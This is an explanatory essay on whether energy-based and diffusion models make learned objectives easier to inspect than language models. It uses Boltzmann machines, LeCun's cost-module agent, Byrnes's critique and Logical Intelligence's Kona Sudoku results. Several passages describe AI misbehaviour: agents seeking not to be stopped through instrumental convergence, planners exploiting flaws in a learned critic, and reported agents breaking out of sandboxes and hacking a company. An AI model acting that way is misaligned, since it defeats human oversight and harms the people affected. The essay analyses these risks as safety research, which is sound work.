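# Whether energy-based and diffusion models make learned objectives easier to inspect than language models do

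## Energies, scores, next-token probabilities and what it means to inspect an objective

An energy-based model (EBM) assigns every possible output a number, called its energy, and ranks low-energy outputs above high-energy ones. The term comes from statistical physics, where a system in contact with heat is more likely to be in a low-energy state than in a high-energy one. Most of today's chatbots use autoregressive transformers, neural networks that generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by computing probabilities for the next one. Many image generators use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

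Some researchers and companies hold that an energy-based model's goals are easier to check than a language model's, because anyone can evaluate the function that the system minimises. Testing that claim requires careful wording, since people use "objective" for at least three different things and the numbers these models return do not all mean the same thing.

### Three things called "the objective"

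The training objective is the loss that developers minimise when they train a model. For a language model, this is usually the negative log-probability of the next token in a large body of text. The learned objective is what the trained model favours, as shown by its scores or behaviour. Engineers also write some goals into a system by hand, and training does not change them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes one such goal, the "intrinsic cost", a hard-wired measure of an agent's discomfort that sits beside a trainable module. A hand-written goal is easy to read, but it reveals little about what the trained parts have learned.

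We inspect a model's learned objective because it can differ from the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects, although the training objective is the same in both cases.

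Hubinger and colleagues split the learned side further. Their "mesa-objective" is the criterion that a trained network uses internally, if it runs a search over possible outputs. Their "behavioural objective" is what an observer would infer from the network's behaviour with perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. The learned objective as defined above is closest to the behavioural one, and it shares a weakness they point out, which is that any object has a behavioural objective of some sort. For example, a bottle cap behaves as if it were optimising for behaving like a bottle cap. A function that fits a system's behaviour is therefore informative only if it is simpler than the behaviour or predicts behaviour nobody has yet observed.

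"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. An EBM that produces its outputs by searching for low energy meets this definition by construction, and energies are attractive because we know where in the program the criterion is. With a language model, nobody can say in advance whether such a criterion exists, let alone where. But knowing where an EBM's criterion is doesn't tell us what it favours, since the energy function can itself be a deep network with billions of weights.

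### What the four kinds of model compute

An EBM turns energies into probabilities with the formula

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where x is a whole configuration (an image, a sentence, a protein sequence) and Z, the partition function, is the sum or integral of exp(−E) over every configuration there is. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Comparing two configurations does not require it, because it cancels in the ratio: p(x₁)/p(x₂) = exp(E(x₂) − E(x₁)). An energy lower by 1 makes a configuration about 2.7 times as probable. The absolute level of an energy means nothing, since adding the same constant to all of them changes Z and leaves every probability as it was.

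The formula puts hardly any restriction on E. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out that any function that takes x and returns a single number will do, and builds an EBM from an ordinary image-classifier architecture. Calling a network energy-based therefore describes how people use its output, and does not by itself make the inside of the network any clearer. This freedom also has a drawback, because the unknown normalising constant makes these models particularly hard to train, as Song and Kingma (2021) note in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*. Developers usually get around this by lowering the energy of the training data and raising the energy of other samples, ideally ones drawn from the model itself.

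**Boltzmann machines** are the EBMs with the most readable energy. Their units are binary, and the energy is a sum of one bias per unit and one coupling per pair:

E(x) = −Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

*Boltzmann Machines* (Hinton, 2024), the slides for Hinton's Nobel lecture, starts from the Hopfield network, an older model with the same kind of energy as a Boltzmann machine. It gives each configuration a "goodness", the sum of the weights between pairs of active units, and defines energy as minus the goodness. For example, three units could stand for rain, umbrella and sunglasses, each 0 or 1, with zero biases, a coupling of +2 between rain and umbrella and −3 between rain and sunglasses. Rain with only an umbrella has energy −2. Rain with only sunglasses has energy +3, which makes it about 148 times less probable. Summing e^(−energy) over all eight configurations gives Z ≈ 12.8, so the model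 assigns rain with only an umbrella a probability of about 58%. In this example, a person can tell what the model favours by reading its weights. With 300 units, the table of couplings still fits in a small file, but Z has 2³⁰⁰ terms, too many for any computer to add up one by one.

In practice, Boltzmann machines usually add hidden units, which correspond to nothing in the data and whose role is determined by training. The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) allows couplings only between visible and hidden units. For visible units x and hidden units h, its energy is E(x, h) = −bᵀx − aᵀh − xᵀAh, where A is the table of couplings. The hidden units are independent of each other given the visible units, so a program can sample a whole layer at once and sum out the hidden units exactly to score x alone. People still have to interpret what each hidden unit represents.

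**Diffusion models** learn the slope of log-probability rather than its value. Developers mix a data point x₀ with Gaussian noise ε to get x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε, and train a network to predict ε from x_t at many noise levels t. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that the best possible noise predictor computes −σ_t ∇ log p_t(x), which is the score of the noisy data multiplied by −σ_t. The score, ∇ log p, is the direction in which log-probability rises fastest, and Z drops out of it because Z doesn't change with x. For data from a standard normal distribution, the score at x = 2 is −2, which points back towards the mean. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 shrinks the score at that point to −0.2. The score captures the broad shape of the distribution at high noise levels and its finer detail at low ones.

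Slopes can be used to recover differences in energy if the network's output is a conservative field, meaning the gradient of a single scalar function. Adding up the slopes along any path between two images then gives the difference between their energies. Dai and Du stress that nothing forces an ordinary diffusion network to be conservative, and if it isn't, its output is not the exact gradient of any energy. Developers can instead build the network to return an energy and differentiate it. This requires an extra backward pass, and Dai and Du report that it has so far produced comparable but not better samples.

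**Autoregressive transformers** write the probability of a sequence as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

At each position, the network returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Normalising these scores turns them into probabilities, which takes little compute because the vocabulary has only tens of thousands of tokens. One pass over a finished text gives the probabilities at all positions. If a three-token sentence has next-token probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09, and its negative log-probability is 2.4. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, accordingly classifies language models as exact density models and EBMs as models that go beyond tractable likelihoods.

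| Model | What one forward pass returns | What a log-probability still needs |
|---|---|---|
| General EBM | One number, the energy of x | log Z, usually out of reach |
| Boltzmann machine | One number, the energy of all units together | log Z, and a sum over hidden units (easy in the restricted version) |
| Diffusion model | A vector with one entry per coordinate of x, at one noise level | Many passes, added up along a path |
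| Autoregressive transformer | Next-token probabilities at every position | Nothing more: add the logs for the tokens that occur |

This table slightly weakens the claim that energies make a model easier to inspect. A language model also gives any text a single number, its normalised probability. The negative log of that probability is an energy with Z equal to 1, and the two families can in principle express the same distributions. If energy-based models have an advantage, it must come from something besides having a number for each output, possibly the simple structure of an energy function like the Boltzmann machine's.

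### Typical is not the same as preferred

Even if an inspector can evaluate an energy at will, its meaning depends on the training data. Developers who train an EBM by maximum likelihood adjust E until the model's probabilities match those of the data as closely as they can. *NAE, Statistically* (2026) shows that the trained network then reproduces the density of the training data, so the energy equals −log p_data plus a constant and measures how typical an input is of that data.

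If a car logs its state once a second on a city commute, 40% of the entries might show it idling at a red light and 1% might show it pulling in at the office. An EBM that fits the log perfectly gives idling an energy of 0.9 and arriving an energy of 4.6, up to a shared constant. These energies correctly reflect how often each state occurs, which depends mostly on the traffic signals. Anyone who took low energy for a goal would wrongly conclude that the driver would rather idle at a red light than reach the office.

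Measurements on animals show the same pattern. Takahashi and El Hady (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior*, analysed 47 recordings of fruit flies, each lasting one to eight days. For the median fly, idling made up only 13% of bouts of behaviour but 49% of the time, because idle bouts last long. In 46 of the 47 flies, the behaviour started most often was not the one that took up the most time. They also prove that time shares take the Boltzmann form in a system with no preferences that runs until it meets a constraint, such as a wall, and then restarts in a randomly drawn behaviour. The average time between restarts corresponds to Z.

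Takahashi and El Hady's simulations include a worse case for anyone trying to infer goals from behaviour. A simulated agent in a box can circle, which keeps it trapped for a long time, or drift, which takes it quickly to the wall. When they rewarded the agent for reaching the wall, it chose to drift more often, but circling still took up more of the recorded time until the strength of the response reached about 3.9 on their scale. Below that point, an energy fitted to time spent would rank circling first, even though it was not rewarded. This does not prove that real flies do not value rest. A tired fly may well want a long idle bout, but we can't tell that from the time record alone.

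Energy does measure preference under one condition: the data must be choices, made with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward. This is the Boltzmann assumption, or Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a person who picks option c from a set C as

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum running over all c′ in C

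where r is the reward and β says how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. Physicists would call 1/β the temperature. Put this beside the EBM formula and the correspondence is plain: E = −β·r, up to a constant. Energy is then reward with the sign turned round, in units that depend on how noisy the chooser is.

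Suppose the driver has two routes to work that differ only in the number of traffic lights, and takes the one with fewer lights nine times out of ten. Under the Boltzmann assumption, β times the difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of fewer lights. The driver and the trips are the same as before, but the data now record choices between available options, so idling lowers the inferred reward. Inverse reinforcement learning represents the environment and the driver's preferences separately. In the maximum-entropy version that Dai and Du set out, the probability of a whole trajectory is the probability that the environment behaves as it did, multiplied by the exponential of the total reward. Traffic signals belong in the first factor and the driver's wishes in the second, whereas an energy fitted to raw trajectories combines the two.

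The assumption can fail in several ways. The analyst may get the set of options wrong, a risk that Jeon and colleagues say arises whenever nobody writes the options down. If the analyst imagines that a driver waiting at a traffic light could have been at the office instead, the driver appears to prefer waiting. The formula itself is also a problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the model satisfies Luce's axiom of choice, under which the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available. A driver who uses a motorway and a back road equally often, then discovers a second, nearly identical back road, should by that rule use each of the three roads a third of the time. It seems more likely that the driver would still take the motorway half the time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the formula is useful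 in practice but calls for richer models, because people's departures from rationality are not just random noise around the best choice.

Language models are trained on both kinds of data. A network trained on web text learns what is typical of web text, including common mistakes, so its probabilities are no better evidence of preference than the driver's log. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns from the comparisons. With two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))), which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says is still the standard model of the human judge. Developers also normally use the same β for all comparisons. The paper proposes varying it so that the reward model gives less weight to judgements that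 a cognitive bias has probably distorted. So even when the data are real choices, the learned reward depends on both people's preferences and the analyst's assumptions about their errors.

### Reading out, auditing and editing

"Inspecting an objective" can mean three tasks of quite different difficulty.

A read-out gives the learned objective in a form that somebody can use, such as a function that scores outcomes or a short description of what the model ranks highly. It succeeds if it predicts the model's rankings in situations that weren't used to produce it. If the claim is that the model has learned the right objective, the read-out should also agree with an independent measurement of the truth, where one exists. The choice of test cases matters. In the maze example, an energy that gives low values to every red door in the training mazes could be responding to doors or to red things.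 Only a test with a blue door or a red ball can distinguish the two. Access to the energy makes each test easy to run, but the inspector still has to think of which tests to try.

An audit looks for unwanted content in the learned objective without knowing in advance what it is. The cleanest way to test an auditing method is for one team to plant a hidden objective in a model and another to search for it. The method succeeds if the auditors identify the planted objective and also clear models that have none. Audits are harder than read-outs because they require a search. A function can score any given output without providing a list of the outputs it scores best. In an energy-based model (EBM), an auditor would want to check low-energy regions far from the data. Dai and Du observe that EBM training rarely visits or corrects these regions when it uses common shortcuts that draw contrasting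 samples from near the data.

An edit succeeds if it changes the learned objective predictably, meaning that the targeted preference moves by about the intended amount, the change holds in new situations, and other preferences stay the same. A readable energy helps only partly, as the toy Boltzmann machine shows. Raising the coupling between rain and umbrella from 2 to 3 lowers the energy of every configuration with both by exactly 1 and leaves all other energies unchanged. But the probabilities all change, because they share the same Z. The probability of rain with an umbrella and no sunglasses rises from 58% to 77%, as intended, but the probability of sunglasses also falls from 19% to 12%, even though no weight attached to sunglasses was changed. This side effect is easy to work out in advance for a machine with three units, but predicting it for a large one requires sampling from the edited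 model, much as it would for a language model.

When no readable energy exists, researchers examine the network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from that activity, such as whether a statement is true. It can show that the information is present but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activity as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set, and researchers hope that people can interpret the individual features. Both tools work on any neural network, including one that outputs an energy.

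## What designers of energy-based systems claim, and what their products show

The best-known case for building AI around an energy comes from Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), sketches an agent that plans by minimising a single number, but reports no trained system. In later talks he has called the approach "objective-driven AI". In his slides (LeCun, 2024), he promises systems that are "controllable & safe" and adds "By design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he named language models as the systems that rely on fine-tuning.

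Logical Intelligence goes further and says that its commercial energy-based model, Kona, makes audit and certification possible. In both cases, what an inspector learns from the cost function depends on whether a person wrote it or training produced it.

### Written and learned parts of LeCun's agent

LeCun's agent runs in a loop. A perception module turns sensor signals into a state s, a list of numbers that stands for the current situation. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module gives each predicted state an energy, and the actor changes the actions to lower the total energy, usually by following the gradient of the cost. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the new situation and replans. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun notes that, unlike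 in the classical version, the world model and the cost function are learned.

The energy has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a fixed measure of immediate discomfort. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force, extreme heat and a low battery, as well as social drives such as finding human pain unpleasant. TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent stores past states with the intrinsic cost that followed, and training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction and that cost. If trips far from the charger have often ended with a flat battery, the critic learns to assign high energy to being far away at 20% charge, even though nothing is wrong yet. IC and TC are both weighted sums of smaller terms, and a configurator module sets the weights to suit the task.

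| Module | What it does | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state | Training |
| World model | Predicts future states | Training |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores immediate discomfort | Designers, who then fix it |
| Critic | Predicts later intrinsic cost | Training |
| Actor | Searches for cheap actions, or acts by reflex | Designers write the search, training supplies the reflexes |
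| Configurator | Sets weights and subgoals | Training, by a method LeCun leaves open |

The safety argument rests mostly on the intrinsic cost. LeCun wants this cost to stay fixed to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He also suggests the configurator adjust it only in simple ways, since complex adjustments could make the agent's drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". The paper mentions guardrails only here, and, as the essay *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out, LeCun doesn't specify those terms.

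Still, the design has an advantage over fine-tuning. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why experts who retrain a language model on good answers can never finish: they cover the common questions, but many rarer ones remain. A cost that the agent evaluates on every plan applies to unfamiliar situations too. For example, a robot that carries trays in a café might have a cost of 1 for each minute and 10 for each person bumped. The short route takes 2 minutes and the long one takes 5. If a toddler is sitting on the short route and the world model predicts a collision, the planner compares a cost of 12 with a cost of 5 and chooses the long route, even if the robot has never practised avoiding toddlers.

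Suppose the perception module fails to detect people that low down. The planner compares 2 with 5 and chooses the short route, and the robot hits the toddler. An inspector who had read the intrinsic cost beforehand would have found nothing wrong with it. The intrinsic cost takes its input from perception and the world model, so even a clear rule about collisions depends on learned modules to recognise or predict one.

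Because planning is slow, LeCun proposes training a policy network to imitate the actions that planning has produced. The agent can then use this network to act directly on the current state, a reactive process that he says "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost". A guardrail influences these actions only through the examples the network learned from, much as fine-tuning influences a language model.

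*Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that interpretability becomes much easier in the kind of agent LeCun proposes, because it plans explicitly with a world model that only makes predictions. The essay makes this conditional on people being able to understand the world model's hidden states. That is a demanding condition, and people who study language models face the same problem with a transformer's hidden states.

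In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun uses "energy" in a second sense, besides discomfort, when he applies it to the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the type of network he wants to use as a world model. This energy measures how typical a situation is, not how desirable, as does the energy fitted to the car log in the previous section. An inspector looking for the agent's goals would therefore have to look in the cost module.

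### Byrnes's objection

The most detailed reply comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he asks what an agent built to this plan would pursue, and concludes that a fixed cost doesn't determine the answer.

Byrnes begins with the simple drives. An agent that minimises hunger, which a programmer might implement by checking the battery charge, has a reason to make sure that nobody can stop it from recharging. It could talk people into plugging it in, or reach a position where it doesn't need permission. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different goals give an agent similar reasons to stay switched on and gain control over its situation. Byrnes argues that deleting hunger, pain and curiosity from the cost wouldn't remove the problem, because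 curiosity may be essential for learning and because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. In this part of the argument, the trouble comes from consequences that aren't written in the cost, even though the cost itself is completely readable.

The social drives are harder to write down. No sensor measures joy in a nearby person, so Byrnes guesses that engineers might pay people to watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy or are in pain. The engineers would then train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze its weights and install it in the intrinsic cost. The network would be "hard-wired" in LeCun's sense because it would never change again, but its content would come from training, so inspecting this part of the intrinsic cost would mean inspecting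 a neural network.

This network has to give sensible scores in situations very different from those in the rated videos. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips so that they constantly praise it, and all five ratings could come out perfect. The critic also has to generalise from past intrinsic costs to the costs of plans nobody has tried. Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because the agent itself looks for inputs on which the networks fail.

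Suppose a critic scores a million plans and gets all but one right. Somebody who checks a thousand at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. But if the error gives a terrible plan the best score, a planner that searches all million will pick that plan every time. Good average accuracy is therefore less reassuring for a critic used in planning than for a network that only labels photographs.

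A commenter on the post objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal variables, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease the first generalisation problem, but thought it could make labelling much harder, because people would have to rate variables that partly encode how the agent is thinking about a scene. He also asked how a fixed cost could keep working with variables that change as the world model learns.

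Byrnes acknowledges that his heroin example depends on a guess about the rating scheme, and LeCun may have had a better one in mind. The argument about the critic doesn't require a guess, because the critic in the 2022 paper is a trained predictor.

Byrnes does see some value in the modular layout. In the same discussion, he says it matters that we know where the world model and the critic are stored, what each does and how each gets updated, even if each consists of a trillion unreadable numbers. He adds in a footnote that if people could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could compare the agent's motivations with the designers' intentions directly, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. On this view, someone inspecting LeCun's design would know which network to examine first but would still have to interpret it.

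### LeCun's statements since then

LeCun does not appear to have answered directly, and he has continued to make the safety claim in general terms. AMI Labs aims for systems that "are controllable and safe", according to a press release quoted in *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*. Brown University's (2026) report on a lecture LeCun gave this year describes world models as crucial to systems that can take safe and meaningful actions.

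LeCun's comments on recent incidents deal mainly with containment. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about AI agents that had broken out of their test environments, including OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July. He answered that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to hold them. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), reported that he said in Seoul in October that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks. According to a Korean report of the same visit, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said developers can fine-tune language models, too, not to give dangerous answers, which is a milder position than the contrast on his slides.

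Better sandboxes would help with any kind of AI, and LeCun may be right that they would have prevented these incidents. But they don't answer Byrnes's question about what a learned critic will score highly in new situations.

### What Logical Intelligence says about Kona

Kona is meant for problems in which many constraints must hold at once. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) says the model learns to assign an energy to a whole reasoning trace (the intermediate steps and plans that lead to an answer). Lower energy means the trace is more consistent with the constraints. Kona works on lists of continuous numbers instead of words, so it can use the gradient of the energy to make small repairs anywhere in a trace. A language model usually has to regenerate everything after the faulty step.

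The claim about Kona most relevant to inspection is that it can score partial traces and so predict which constraint is violated and which step introduced the contradiction. A single number isn't enough for this, as a hand-written energy for Sudoku shows. In a solved Sudoku, every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Suppose each of these 27 groups has a penalty equal to the number of pairs of equal digits in it, and the energy is the sum of the penalties. A correct grid has energy 0. If we swap two digits that are in the same row but in different boxes, the energy rises to 4, because two columns and two boxes now contain a repeated digit. We need the 27 separate penalties to identify those columns and boxes, because the total shows only that something is wrong.

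A learned energy can't be broken down by rule unless its designers build that in. Its gradient can still indicate which cells of a Sudoku grid to change, and that may be enough to repair the grid. But the system needs a further step to get from "changing this cell lowers the energy" to "this column has two sevens", and Logical Intelligence does not explain how Kona does this.

Logical Intelligence's product page, *Kona 1.0*, promises more than the company's January post. It carries the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability" and says that Kona "replaces trust with proof" and makes "certification, audit, and deployment possible". The January post describes a useful score for unfinished plans as informative "even if imperfectly", and a learned score that can be wrong is not a proof. The company does report proofs for a near-perfect result on PutnamBench, a mathematics benchmark, but it credits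 them to Aleph, a separate system that coordinates Kona, language models and other tools. Those solutions are formally verifiable, so a proof checker can establish that they are correct without anyone looking at an energy score.

Patrick Hillmann, the company's strategy chief, has also stressed that the outcomes are deterministic, according to TWiT.tv's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Repeatable behaviour makes testing easier, but a deterministic model with a mistaken energy function will make the same mistake each time. According to the same page, developers train such a model on data for the task, and desired results get low energy. An audit would have to check whether the results with low energy are the desired ones.

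### The Sudoku demonstration

The main public evidence for Kona is a live Sudoku contest against language models. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that in about a week Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles, taking 313 milliseconds on average. A group of language models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 2% overall, and the best, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. The computing cost about $4 for Kona and roughly $11,000 for the language models.

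The company switched off code execution for all the models, because a language model could otherwise have written a short program that tries digits until the grid works. This is reasonable for a test of reasoning without tools, but a user with a Sudoku problem would leave code execution on. The company also says it did not train Kona on solved puzzles, and that in a separate experiment the model learned the rules from solutions with half the content masked. It does not say in what form Kona received the constraints in the main demonstration.

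Outsiders can watch the contest and check the finished grids. The announcement names no paper, code or weights, and without them nobody outside the company can compute the energy of a grid they choose. An inspector with that access could diagnose each of the 3.8% of puzzles that Kona failed to solve with two evaluations, one of the wrong grid and one of the correct solution. If the wrong grid has the lower energy, the model has learned the wrong objective. If the correct solution has the lower energy, the objective ranked the two properly and the search failed to find the better one.

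Logical Intelligence presents robotics firmware, industrial control, chip design, energy grids and high-frequency trading as the same kind of problem. But its announcements give measured results for Kona only on Sudoku, and no figures from customer pilots. LeCun himself says in the conversation with Manyika that "if an advance is not published, it’s not research", because people who work in secret can fool themselves.

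Other groups have published energy-based Sudoku solvers. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned energy with 1.8 million parameters, with code, that reaches 99.9% on Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of hard puzzles. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (Whittington, 2026) reports 99.996% on the same benchmark after 42 milliseconds of training on one graphics processor. Whittington considers this a good sign for energies but warns against using "trivially solvable benchmarks like Sudoku" to test whether reasoning methods scale. These results make Kona's score believable, but that score is weak evidence about industrial control systems.

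### Why known rules are a poor test of reading an objective

If a user types the rules of Sudoku into a solver as 27 penalties, anyone who reads the energy sees the rules the user typed. The same is true when a factory sets its control system to keep a boiler below 10 bar. The rule is easy to audit because a person wrote it, and the factory could run the same check on commands from a language model. An energy-based planner can also use the rule to search for a plan that satisfies it, instead of only rejecting bad ones. That makes the system more capable, but the learned parts are still as hard to read as before.

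Kona is a less clear case, because Logical Intelligence says that the model learned the rules of Sudoku. But those rules are already known, so we can check a finished grid without looking at its energy. A 96% solve rate therefore doesn't show whether the energy is readable. Testing that would require inspecting the learned energy and comparing it with the rules.

Whittington's model comes closer to this. It is a learned version of an energy that John Hopfield and David Tank introduced in the 1980s, and Whittington reports that its weights are interpretable and learn the puzzle's constraints. Classical energies of this type consist of biases and pairwise couplings, as in a Boltzmann machine. A Sudoku needs 729 binary units, one for each possible digit in each cell. Its rules forbid 10,206 of the 265,356 possible pairs of units, such as two sevens in one row or two digits in one cell, so an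 inspector could check the learned couplings against a complete list. Few tasks allow this check, which works for Sudoku because its rules concern pairs, the only kind of rule that a table of couplings displays directly.

In a more demanding test, a developer could train a model only on grids whose centre cell is never a 5, then ask people who don't know this to find what is unusual about the model. In an energy made of biases and couplings, the rule could show up as one strongly negative bias among 729, and a patient reader would probably spot it. If the energy were a deep network, the inspectors could score as many grids as they liked, but to find the rule they would first have to think of comparing grids by their centre digit.

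## Theory: language models and energy-based models can express the same preferences

Inspectors could run the same search on a language model by writing each grid out as text and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every energy over complete texts there is a next-token model with the same probabilities, and vice versa. So for a single model whose probabilities we can already compute, an inspector learns little new from the energy framing about what the model favours. But the proof concerns functions of unlimited size, so it doesn't guarantee the same match between real networks, which are limited.

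### How a next-token score contains the future

Blondel and colleagues work with rewards, which are energies with the sign reversed. An EBM assigns probability exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x) to a response y given a prompt x, where R is the reward of the whole response. They write R as a sum of smaller rewards r(s, t), one for each token t in its context s (the prompt and all earlier tokens). Any R can be written this way, because we can put all of R on the last token and set the earlier rewards to zero.

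An autoregressive model's unnormalised score for a possible next token is called a logit, written q(s, t). The two models agree on every response if

q(s, t) = r(s, t) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, t′)), with the sum running over all tokens t′

where s′ is the context after adding t, and V(s′) is zero once the response has ended. Each logit is therefore an immediate reward plus a "soft value", which summarises the rewards of everything that could follow. The log-sum-exp in the second line is a smooth version of the maximum. For the numbers 2 and 0 it gives 2.13, slightly more than the larger of the two.

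To derive these equations, we start from the last token of a response with rewards r₁, …, r_N. Summing exp(r₁ + … + r_N) over all choices of that token gives exp(r₁ + … + r_{N−1}) · exp(V(s_N)), where s_N is the context just before it. The probability of the shortened text therefore has the same form as that of the full text, with V(s_N) added to the reward of its final token. Dividing the full text's probability by the shortened text's gives the last token's probability, exp(r_N − V(s_N)), which is the autoregressive formula. We can repeat this step for each earlier token back to the prompt, where V(x) equals log Z(x).

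Reinforcement learning researchers call this recursion the soft Bellman equation. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) explains that an autoregressive model is a policy whose states are the beginnings of texts and whose actions are tokens. Solving the equation usually takes repeated approximation, because an agent can return to an earlier state. But each token makes the text longer, so no state occurs twice and one backward pass gives the exact solution.

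The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum response length, and finite rewards, so that no permitted response has probability zero. It also assumes that q and r can be any functions, as if each were a huge table with a separate entry for every token in every context.

### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, each either a or b, and the rewards are as follows.

| Sequence | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability | Log-probability |
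|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 7.39 | 0.534 | −0.63 |
| ab | 0 | 1.00 | 0.072 | −2.63 |
| ba | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | −1.63 |
| bb | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | −1.63 |

The third column sums to Z ≈ 13.83. To build the matching next-token model, we put the whole reward on the second token. After a, the logits are 2 and 0, and their soft value is log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13. After b, both logits are 1, and their soft value is log(2e) ≈ 1.69. These soft values are the logits of the first token, so the model starts with a about 61% of the time. After an initial a, it writes another a about 88% of the time, which gives aa its probability of 0.534.

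The log-probabilities of aa and ba differ by exactly 1, the difference between their rewards. The first-token logits differ by 0.43, which isn't the difference between any two rewards in the table. The average reward is 1 both for sequences that start with a and for those that start with b, but the logits are log-sum-exps, which give extra weight to the best continuation. Raising only the reward of ab, from 0 to 2, raises the first-token logit for a to 2.69, while the gap between the log-probabilities of aa and ba remains 1. To find the model's preferences, an inspector should therefore compare complete sequences.

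Another problem with rewards for individual tokens is that the next-token probabilities don't determine them. The probabilities determine the reward of a whole response, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how to divide it among the tokens. Suppose we add 5 to both logits that follow a first a. The probabilities stay the same, because the 5 cancels when the model normalises. But if we use the equations to work out rewards from the new logits, each second token after a gains 5 and the first a loses 5, so the totals are unchanged. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) describes this as an extra degree of freedom in the softmax (the normalising step) and uses it to define an energy inside an autoregressive model.

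### What an inspector gets from the conversion

Running the equations backwards on a real language model takes little work, since r(s, t) = q(s, t) − V(s′). When we add these rewards up over a response, all the soft values cancel except the one at the prompt:

R(x, y) = log p(y | x) + V(x)

This is the model's own log-probability plus a constant, and anyone who can run the conversion already has the log-probability. For read-outs from a standard language model, the energy framing therefore adds no information about how the model ranks responses.

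Unlike the probabilities, the raw logits preserve the size of the log-sum-exp at each position. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) uses its negative as a "token-level energy" and treats a low value as a sign of confidence. In tests on the box-pushing game Sokoban, this energy, averaged over the tokens that encode actions, had a correlation of 0.54 with how much rewards varied within a group of attempts. Over the reasoning tokens, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise. This energy can therefore be useful for training as a sign of uncertainty, but it is a different energy from R, and a low value doesn't mean that the model prefers the text.

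Converting an EBM into a language model takes far more computation than the reverse. According to Blondel and colleagues, turning a language model into an EBM takes a number of operations equal to the vocabulary size times the response length, while turning an EBM into a language model takes the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. For 50,000 tokens and a ten-token response, that is 500,000 operations against about 10⁴⁷. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the difference to paying the same debt in instalments, one per token, or all at once.

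Developers can instead train a network to approximate the right logits. If q* are the exact logits for a given EBM and q are the network's, Blondel and colleagues prove that

KL(p_q ‖ p_EBM) ≤ 2N · max |q* − q|

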